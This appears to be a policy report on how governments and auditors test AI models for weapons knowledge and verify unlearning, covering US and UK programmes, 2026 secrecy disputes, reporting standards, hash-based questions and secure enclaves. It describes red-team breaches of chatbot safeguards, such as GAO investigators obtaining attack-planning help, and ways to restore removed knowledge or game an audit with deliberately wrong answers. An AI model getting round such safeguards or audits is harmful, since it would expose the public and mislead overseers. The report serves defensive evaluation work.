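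Under the nuclear instructions, NNSA was to seek within 120 days the ability to test models quickly and systematically, in facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests and use Restricted Data. The plan included automated tests, an interface for red teaming, and the technical and legal means to move private models into those facilities. NNSA would have at most 30 days after receiving a model to complete its initial evaluations.

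That is tight but possible. If each rating took three minutes, four experts working full time could grade three versions of a model in about a month, in a test the size of the Biothreat Benchmark Generation pilot. But they would need clearances and the right specialities, and would have to leave their other work.

Biden also told the department to test models largely unmodified and, as appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material). Testing after fine-tuning is the closest the memorandum comes to a recovery test, although it was meant to measure how capable a model could become rather than whether a developer had removed knowledge or only suppressed it. NNSA could in principle train a copy on real weapons data, which no private auditor could lawfully do. The altered copy might then be Restricted Data itself, and NNSA could never return it to the developer.

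The Energy Department had to send the President a summary of its findings at least once a year and recommend any corrective action, including steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. So the White House thought a commercial model might disclose nuclear secrets. This gives some support to Zhang and Henderson's argument that the Act could apply to a model's output, though the requirement came from a presidential memorandum, not a court ruling.

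Classified chemical and biological testing was at an earlier stage. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for it, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project with suitable experts and facilities. The roadmap had to consider, among other things, how to keep others from mistaking the tests for offensive weapons development. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright, and a rival state could reasonably suspect a weapons programme if government scientists asked a model to plan a biological attack and then checked in a secret laboratory whether the plan would work. Publishing the tests would reassure the rival state but might help terrorists.

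The 120-day deadline fell in February 2025 and the others later, all after Donald Trump had become president. The required reports went to the White House and didn't have to be published, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the instructions the agencies carried out. Testing a private company's model also required that company's cooperation.

### TRAINS and the agreements with companies

The most visible result was a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced it in November 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, as a way to carry out the memorandum. The AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, chaired the taskforce. The founding members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health,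 and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. Its agenda included nuclear, chemical and biological security. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) describes CAISI's national security tests as covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It doesn't mention nuclear ones, which fits the old division of labour. CAISI's agreements with developers exempt it from their terms of service so that it can attack their models, and provide for confidential sharing of results. Other agreements give it access to private tests from organisations including SecureBio and RAND. One of the taskforce's aims is to pass findings to national security agencies for use in their own work, so a weapons finding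 may be read by many people in government and by no one outside it.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements "support testing in classified environments" and let CAISI examine models before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards, which an auditor would need to check whether weapons knowledge had been removed. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, bringing the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

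CAISI said in the same announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It didn't say how many concerned chemistry or biology, or whether any were classified. An agreement that allows classified testing doesn't show that any has taken place. Companies' models can run on classified government networks. NNSA (2025) announced that a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos, one of its laboratories, was running OpenAI's reasoning models. Scientists there use them for national security research, and the announcement isn't about testing the models' risks.

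CAISI, which had become CAISSI by October 2026, also works with unclassified questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a chemistry test from CAISSI's partnership with the company Scale AI. DualChem has 600 questions that are withheld from the public, and its makers used it to test about 30 models. It is meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. Its questions are secret because its owners choose not to release them, not because they are classified, so it is closer to SecureBio's tests than to NNSA's.

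### What changed in June 2026

Two documents from June 2026 changed the official basis for this work. The first, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, requires a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. If a model crosses a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency can designate it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

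The order doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it wouldn't cover a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Agencies with early access to a covered model could also ask the developer for permission to test the model's weapons knowledge, but the order doesn't direct them to.

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. NSPM-11 requires agencies to develop standard methods for testing AI for national security use and to plan a test range. But those provisions concern the reliability and security of AI that the government itself adopts. The memorandum's public text does not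 require testing commercial models for knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A classified annex was due within 90 days, by early September. The annex or a statute could require testing, so the public text shows only that Trump withdrew the earlier instructions and didn't openly replace them. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether testing is required, because the requirement itself may be secret.

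Withdrawing an instruction to test doesn't forbid testing. Before NSM-25 appeared, the Department of Energy signed an agreement with the Commerce Department that records the Energy Department's ability to test AI for national security threats (Department of Energy, 2024). The agreement didn't depend on the memorandum, but it may no longer apply. The Department of Energy's undated web page *AI* says that the department, through NNSA, leads tests of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk. The wording closely follows the department's 2024 announcement about NSM-25, so it may be left over from that time.

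The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, also covers biology. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan calls for CAISI to lead evaluations of advanced models with developers and with agencies that have biological expertise, much as NSM-25 did. These are recommendations, but the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reflect the plan, so weapons tests may continue because companies and agencies want them to. The weakness of this arrangement is that a company with something to hide can decline to be tested.

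The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't fix this. Six companies voluntarily promised internal controls to monitor models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, with 120 days to report to him. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's areas of focus include biosecurity and that its report is supposed to cover standards for advanced models. The report could lead to a new testing duty, but the group's own task is to advise.

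### Testing in Britain

UK AISI works with British defence and security agencies too. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, to assess the risks of advanced AI. The laboratory's scientists at Porton Down specialise in defence against chemical and biological weapons. They would be well suited to writing hazardous questions or grading the answers, but the announcement doesn't show that they do either, or whether the work is classified.

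Companies have told the public more about the access they give. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes internal documents about its safeguards and models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. During critical periods, the teams were in touch daily. The unprotected versions let testers measure what the model could do and judge how harmful its answers were. However, most of the work Anthropic describes involved trying to get past the safeguards. The testers found weaknesses, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. This is good evidence that governments can find faults the company missed, but the faults were in the barriers around the knowledge. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced a testing agreement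 with UK AISI in May 2026, alongside its American one.

UK AISI has sometimes published weapons-related results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported that several models, identified only by code names, had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. For NNSA's pilot, by contrast, Axios could name the models but not report the findings. Neither kind of disclosure lets an outsider find out what a particular model knows.

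### Whether any government has audited removal

The published accounts of these American and British tests describe evaluations of what models can do, attempts to defeat safeguards, and the nuclear classifier, but no audit of knowledge removal. A government may have audited a developer's removal in secret, or as an unreported part of a broader test.

The closest public work is from UK AISI, whose staff helped write *Deep Ignorance* and Maiwald and colleagues' study of filtered protein models. Both studies compared filtered models with unfiltered ones and tried to restore what the filter had removed. But the researchers trained those models themselves, used unclassified material, and weren't checking a company's claim about a product. Such a check would need the company's help.

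CAISI and UK AISI can already get models without safeguards, and NNSA has the classified knowledge to write hard questions. The accounts contain no mention of an unfiltered model for comparison. A tester would need one to tell whether the filter caused a model to fail the classified questions.

That is a particular problem for nuclear weapons. If Khlaaf is right that the secrets were never in the training data, a developer can remove only the public physics and engineering from which a capable model might work them out. An audit would then have to test whether an unfiltered model gets closer to a secret answer than the filtered one, which only cleared experts could judge. NNSA could compare the two models in the same secure facility, but the developer would first have to build the unfiltered model and give the government this more dangerous version to show that the public one is safer.

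## What audit results can be published

If NNSA ever ran that comparison, outsiders might never hear of it. Nearly everyone who wants to know whether a model has lost its weapons knowledge depends on what testers are willing and allowed to publish. Companies and researchers have written rules for reporting such tests without spreading hazardous information. Under these rules, developers could be much more open than most have been. The US government has become more secretive since the spring of 2026.

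### Sorting an audit into three tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, divides information from biological tests of AI models into public, trusted and private tiers. The trusted tier is for government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers. The private tier is for people who need the information to act on it, such as the developer of a flawed model or a national security agency. The Forum wrote the tiers for tests of dangerous abilities, but the parts of a removal audit fit them fairly well.

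| Part of a removal audit | Tier | What can change the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scientific field and type of test | Public | A revealing sub-field can stay private |
| Graders' qualifications | Public | Less detail if it draws attention to a threat |
| Model and version | Public | Withheld if the result exposes a serious weakness |
| A sample question | Public | Only without hazardous details |
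| Score on a public test such as WMDP | Public | Nothing |
| Overall scores on private questions | Public | Withheld if they expose an unrepaired weakness |
| Limitations | Public | Nothing |
| Topic list and the attack it assumes | Trusted | Mostly private for the gravest threats |
| Scores by topic | Trusted | A general summary can be public |
| Method of the recovery test | Trusted | The hours of effort can be public |
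| A specific way to restore a named model's knowledge | Private | Shared more widely after a repair or a set time |
| Questions, reference answers and recovery texts | Private | Evaluators may share questions through trusted networks |

The trusted tier includes competitors and suppliers, so an auditor who sent a topic list to everyone in it would have little control over who read it next. The Forum also has no category for a model copy that has regained the removed knowledge. That copy belongs in the private tier at least.

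Whether some findings can be published depends on the result, and this can itself leak information. Suppose an auditor reports on a company's models every few months and gives the overall score whenever the removal has worked. Readers can infer from the first report without a score that the removal has failed. To avoid this, the auditor could decide before each test which figures to publish, whatever they turn out to be. But the Forum advises testers to hold back a finding that exposes an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. A fixed delay would satisfy both aims. If every report came out three months after the developer received it, readers could infer nothing from the wait, and the developer would have time for repairs.

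This wouldn't work as well for an openly released model, since nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded. The Forum suggests that testers could share a weakness more widely after a preset period, such as 12 months, but that helps only if people have switched to other models by then.

The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability than when they warn that it has one. Outsiders need to be able to challenge a reassuring claim, and a model that lacks the ability gives an attacker less to exploit. By this argument, a developer who says it has removed virology knowledge from a model should publish more than one who says its model is dangerous. The argument is right about the scores and methods but less convincing about the questions, which remain hazardous however badly the audited model answers them,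 because they could guide a person or a different model.

### How STREAM treats withheld details

The tiers cover who may see a fact, but not which facts a reader needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological test. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns a point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The criteria cover the threat the test is meant to measure, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the scores, the comparison with a human or other baseline, and the conclusions.

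Most audit results contain no information about how to make a weapon. Even if every question is secret, a company can state the number of questions, the marking method, how often the graders agreed, which safeguards were active and how many times it ran the test. For a removal audit, the most important of these details is which safeguards were active, because without it a reader can't tell whether the model lost the knowledge or refused to answer.

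Under McCaslin and colleagues' criteria, a company can leave out a required detail that would be hazardous to publish. It isn't penalised if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the public report. If the institute confirms only that it received the questions, readers learn very little. A statement that its specialists checked the answer key and found that the questions covered the stated subject would be more useful.

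STREAM also requires a sample question and answer for each test, with hazardous parts blacked out if necessary. The paper's example hides the organism and the procedure but shows the form of the task, roughly how much text is missing, and how difficult the question is compared with the others. In a removal audit, the model's answers from before and after the removal would be more informative than a single answer. Even if the later answer is wrong, a specialist would have to review it before it is printed in full, because confirming that an answer is wrong rules out one possibility for an attacker.

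Under another criterion, a company should say which scores would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose them before the test. In the paper's invented example, the company registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work at an expert level. An auditor checking removal could likewise register the score of a model that never learned the material as the pass mark. Without a pass mark set in advance, a company can call almost any drop in the score a success.

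STREAM rates only how a test is reported, so a report can meet every criterion and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say so, and warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. They wrote it for question-and-answer tests, so an auditor would need to add criteria for a recovery test, including how much training the copies received and how a comparison model responded to that training.

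### What developers leave out

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, reviews what eight developers had published about biological risk by June 2025. Benchmarks, which Ho and Berg define as automatically graded tests with fixed answers, made up four of Anthropic's ten biological tests, two of OpenAI's four and four of Google DeepMind's five. The rest included red teaming, answers graded by hand and trials of how much a model helps people plan. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek to show whether those companies had run such tests.

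The share of benchmarks matters because outsiders could interpret little else. For the most common benchmarks, a public paper describes the questions and the method. This let Ho and Berg catch a probable mistake in Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4. The document described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, meaning that models had little room left to improve, but the best score at the time was 43.8%.

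Anthropic's trial of how much AI helps people acquire biological weapons is hard to interpret because the company didn't publish the range of possible scores. It set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet, and those people scored 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Publishing the range would not have helped anyone make a weapon. Ho and Berg accept that fear of information hazards explains some omissions but doubt that it explains all of them, noting that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find. Even so, Anthropic published more than any other developer they reviewed, and none of the others gave a clear risk threshold for any individual test.

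McCaslin and colleagues found similar gaps in model reports, which often omit basic facts about method. Some companies alter a published test without clearly explaining the changes. The researchers also cite earlier work on companies that report scores only for models with safeguards in place. Those scores understate how dangerous the models would be if someone got past the safeguards.

Reports from 2026 also vary in how much they disclose. Reflection AI did not explain its question count for the virology test. Following STREAM might have clarified the count, because it requires a company that used only part of a test to state how many questions it used, how it chose them and how many the full test contains. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's score, the state of the safeguards and the time its specialists had spent, without revealing any questions.

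### What the law lets companies redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release one of the most advanced AI models. The largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years.

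SB 53 doesn't require the company to send that full text to anyone. The largest companies send California's emergency services office separate summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted report in an investigation.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives the regulator more information than the public. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and may redact it only where national security law requires. They publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Because of the exception for national security law, the AI Office would be unlikely to receive Restricted Data from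 an American company, even if NNSA had shared some with the company.

More officials may soon ask for the confidential versions. According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), Virginia's governor has told a state taskforce to request the confidential briefings and reports that companies give other regulators, including the European AI Office and New York's financial regulator. Sharing full reports with more offices makes it harder for a company to tell each regulator something different, but it also creates more places from which the reports can leak.

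Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires anyone to test whether a model has lost knowledge. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore be breaking the law if it announced that it had removed weapons knowledge when its own recovery tests showed otherwise. Outsiders would be unlikely to discover this from a report with the recovery tests redacted.

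### How the US government stopped publishing

STREAM's approach to hazardous details depends on an independent institute that can make a public statement. In the United States the obvious candidate was CAISI, a civilian agency that could therefore share findings with the public. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the following Monday the announcement page was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

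In June, Hindustan Times published a Wall Street Journal story, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that gave an explanation. People familiar with the matter said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. They said officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. The order concerns cyber operations, but the halt applied to CAISI's model assessments in general, and CAISI's remit includes chemistry and biology.

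By early August the administration had finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release that Trump had ordered in June, and had shown it to a group of companies but not to the public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the method for measuring cyber abilities and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the decision to keep it private "baffling". The framework was supposed to include rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and which "trusted partners" would get early access.

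The White House had still not published its framework in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say whether they had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but the public could not read the criteria. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor.

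Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The group sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Two weeks later the government had handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

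In a letter dated 30 October, the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a little-known news site. By 8 November CAISI, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader. Its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and it had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the public reports had stopped.

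### Secrecy about hazards and secrecy about process

These events involve two kinds of secrecy with different justifications. Secrecy about hazards covers information that would help someone cause harm or evade a test, such as test questions and answers, and ways to restore the knowledge removed from a model. Secrecy about process covers who tested the model, under what rules and authority, and what happened after a bad result. Publishing information about the process can embarrass an official or a company, but it seldom helps anyone build a weapon.

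The government's reasons for withholding the 60 pages show the difference. Bot Mutiny reports that seven of the pages are a draft executive order, which the government withheld to protect presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The government identified this draft as the record on the framework's legal authority, but didn't claim that releasing it would endanger national security. Another seven pages are the framework, for which it cited national security and other exemptions. The remaining 46 pages are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may have early access. For these it cited national security and commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn the partners' names from companies' private customer lists.

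Some of the national security claims may be sound. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order for leaving the public and even many security professionals uninformed, but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A list of firms with early access to a powerful model could also help thieves choose targets. It is less clear why all seven pages of the framework would be dangerous to publish, since they are expected to include rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. A judge can read withheld records privately and decide whether such claims are sound, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these records.

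Officials also have reasons for confidentiality that don't depend on danger. Companies may be more willing to submit unreleased models if competitors can't learn about them. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said that the White House would not release material merely because it was unclassified. These reasons may justify waiting to publish until a model is released, but they don't justify keeping the rules secret permanently. Readers have no reason to give a company credit for passing a review if nobody outside can see its rules.

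The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released a report on 18 November 2026 that gave information about its testing but withheld hazardous details. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO named the four products, explained how it chose them, and reported that getting usable information from each took less than 12 hours. It withheld the prompts and methods, and did not link results to specific products in its detailed findings. It also accepted Anthropic's point that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the products.

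GAO tested safeguards against conventional attacks, and its report does not cover whether a model has lost knowledge. But an auditor of knowledge removal could publish a similar report, stating that the audit took place, who carried it out and paid for it, how the auditor chose the model, and how the company responded.

### Controlled access as a middle course

Researchers can give hazardous data to a custodian who decides who may see it, instead of publishing it or withholding it from everyone. Microsoft scientists and their colleagues did this with data from a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, such as toxins, and tested whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would still recognise the corresponding sequences. Some of the programs missed many of the sequences, and their makers improved the programs before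 the study was published. The paper reports the overall findings. The researchers gave the detailed data and some of the code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva.

A scientist who wants the data tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and an approved user signs an agreement that can require secrecy. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, so someone who needs only the less dangerous data doesn't get the rest. An endowment pays for the service. The arrangement also allows restrictions to be lifted later and another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

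An auditor could deposit the questions, the model's answers, the graders' ratings and the scores by topic in the same way. A vetted virologist could then look for wrong reference answers, as outsiders have been able to do with WMDP. This would be a middle option between a public summary and a sealed file. A journal or regulator could require it without having to store anything hazardous itself.

Each approved reader is another person who could leak the questions, so the auditor would have to replace the questions sooner. If the audited company had a say in who gets access, it could keep out its critics. The custodian should therefore choose the reviewers and publish how many requests it receives and refuses. It would have more control if it let reviewers work on its computers, as some medical data services do, than if it sent them files. None of these arrangements would work for Restricted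 Data, which IBBIS could not lawfully hold or share.

### One audit, written up for the public

Suppose a developer says that it has used unlearning to remove practical virology knowledge from a model. Customers can use the model only through the company's servers and can't train it further. An auditor tests the claim and publishes this invented statement:

> The auditor tested the March release of the model on its own computers, in a version without refusals or web access. Eleven virologists, none employed by the developer, wrote 400 private four-option questions, and a second specialist checked every answer. The original model scored 62%, the treated model 30%, and a comparison model that never saw the removed texts 28%, each with a sampling margin of about five points. The auditor had decided beforehand that a score above 35% would be a failure. On 400 questions about ordinary biology,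 the original model scored 71% and the treated model 70%. The auditor then trained copies of the treated and comparison models for 20 hours on published research related to the subject. The treated copy reached 43% and the comparison copy 41%, and the auditor has destroyed both. It withholds the topics, the scores by topic and the training texts because they could guide misuse. A government institute has read all of this material and confirms that the answer key is sound and that the questions cover practical virology. The test did not cover chemistry, nuclear physics or the planning of long projects. The developer paid for the audit and did not see the questions.

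From these results, a reader can calculate that the removal eliminated (62 − 30) / (62 − 28), or about 94%, of the advantage that the knowledge gave. The 2-point gap between the treated and comparison models has a margin of error of about 6.3 points if the two scores vary independently, so the true gap could be as large as 8.3 points. In that case, the treated model might have kept nearly a quarter of the original 34-point advantage. Both copies gained 13 points in the recovery test, which suggests that they learned from the new texts and that the treated model had little hidden knowledge to restore.

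The statement can include the recovery result because customers can't retrain this model. If the developer had released the model openly and the treated copy had improved much faster than the comparison copy, attackers would have learned from the same paragraph that brief retraining can restore the removed knowledge. The auditor would then have had to leave out the recovery scores or delay publishing them under a rule set in advance.

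A reader still can't check:

- whether the 400 questions cover the knowledge that matters most, or mostly repeat a few techniques;
- whether the reference answers are right;
- which questions the treated model still answered correctly, and whether those are the hardest to look up;
- whether the comparison model really never saw the removed texts;
- whether better texts or longer training would have brought more back;
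- whether the auditor ran other tests and left them out;
- whether the version tested, apart from its missing safeguards, is the one that customers use;
- whether anyone kept a retrained copy.

If the auditor deposited the material with a custodian such as IBBIS, a vetted virologist could check the coverage and the answer key, see which answers the treated model still got right, and judge the quality of the training texts. The developer's training records might resolve the doubt about the comparison model. But no deposited file could prove that the auditor had tested the same model customers use, or that nobody had kept a copy.

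## Proving a result without revealing the questions

A deposited file can't show which model the auditor tested, but cryptography can help show this. It may also allow an audit in which the auditor doesn't show the developer its questions and the developer doesn't hand over its model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. They also know of no case in which a developer gave an outsider an unprotected copy of a leading model just to keep a test secret. Developers have even more reason to withhold the models needed for a removal audit, because those models are more dangerous than the public version.

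### Publishing the answers in scrambled form

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing test questions, each with a hash of its answer. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords themselves.

Each expert writes questions, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor. The auditor then sends every expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the questions they can and hash those answers too. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes differ, and publishes the rest with their hashes. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the replies and count the matches. The auditor never has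 a readable answer, so a thief who broke into its systems would find only hashes of the answers.

A model's reply has to match the hashed answer exactly. If the pottery's experts hashed "780 °C for forty minutes", a model that answered "forty minutes at 780 °C" would get no credit. The auditor could ask for just the two numbers, but couldn't use exact matching to test whether the model can explain the method. Bricman recommends questions with obscure but unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical.

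The main weakness is that an attacker can hash possible answers until one matches. If there are a million candidates and each takes a second to hash, one processor can try them all in under twelve days. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary computer, which would raise the total to almost two years. But an attacker who rented 100 cores could finish in a week. Short answers are much easier to guess. Suppose a rival knows that the pottery's temperature is a multiple of ten between 600 and 1,200 °C, and that the time is a multiple of five minutes up to two hours. That leaves 61 × 24, or 1,464, possible answers, which a single core could try in just over a day. Bricman also mixes the question into each hash. This stops attackers from reusing one table of hashes across questions, but doesn't slow an attack on a single question.

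An AI model can shorten the search by ranking the guesses. Even a model that kept only traces of the removed knowledge might include the right answer among its hundred best guesses. An attacker could then use the published hash to identify that answer in less than two hours, undoing part of the removal.

The questions also remain readable, which Bricman acknowledges is an attention hazard. He suggests hiding the dangerous ones among less sensitive ones, but this makes the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% without knowing any of the dangerous answers, or score 10% while knowing all of them. He also considers locking later questions with a key made from the right answers to earlier ones, but in an audit of knowledge removal, a model that had lost the first answers couldn't unlock the rest.

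Even with perfect questions, a hash can show that someone knows an answer but not that they don't, because a developer who wants a low score can submit wrong answers. Bricman considers the protocol useful only to people who genuinely want to measure a model they have access to. The protocol is therefore a poor way for the developer of a private model to prove that knowledge was removed, though anyone could recheck the score of an openly released model.

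### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave can run the model on the questions without letting the computer's operator see either. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the processor, which encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine processor.

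Trask and colleagues describe a test in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the auditor prepares the questions and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both request the attestation and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
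4. If necessary, each supplies a dummy model or question set so that the other can write compatible code.
5. Both upload their real material and code through encrypted channels.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts of its own, but software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

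This protects both sides if the software has no serious flaw and the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them. Enclave hardware has failed before, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks on it. The paper suggests repeating an audit on different manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to believe, but warns that one broken enclave could then leak everything. If the questions are about weapons, a leak would be worse than a doubtful score, so the auditor should probably use only one type of hardware.

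An enclave might also be a good place for a recovery test. The approved program could train a copy of the model, test it and release the score, and the copy would become unreadable when the enclave shut down. This would largely settle whether anyone had kept a retrained copy. None of the pilots described below included such training, which would need more computing power than asking it questions.

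### What the pilots ran

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes open-source software for analysing data that its owners don't want to share. It partnered with the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, and later ran a pilot with the institute and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that this 2024 pilot used stand-ins for both sides' secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the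 pilot missed the "central milestone" of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a larger prototype. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave had no graphics chip and processed 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip without an enclave. They say in their introduction that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but this seems to be the figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The prices they list are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics chip, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. They expect a graphics chip with enclave support to reduce this to about five times. Trask and colleagues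 cite a much lower figure of under 5% extra computing from NVIDIA, which makes such chips.

The Cambridge researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general exam, compared with 58.9% for the original. Their protocol can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they treat an audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation. That approximation is doubtful for unlearning, because Sadhu and colleagues found that compression can restore some of the removed knowledge. The auditor should test the version that customers will use.

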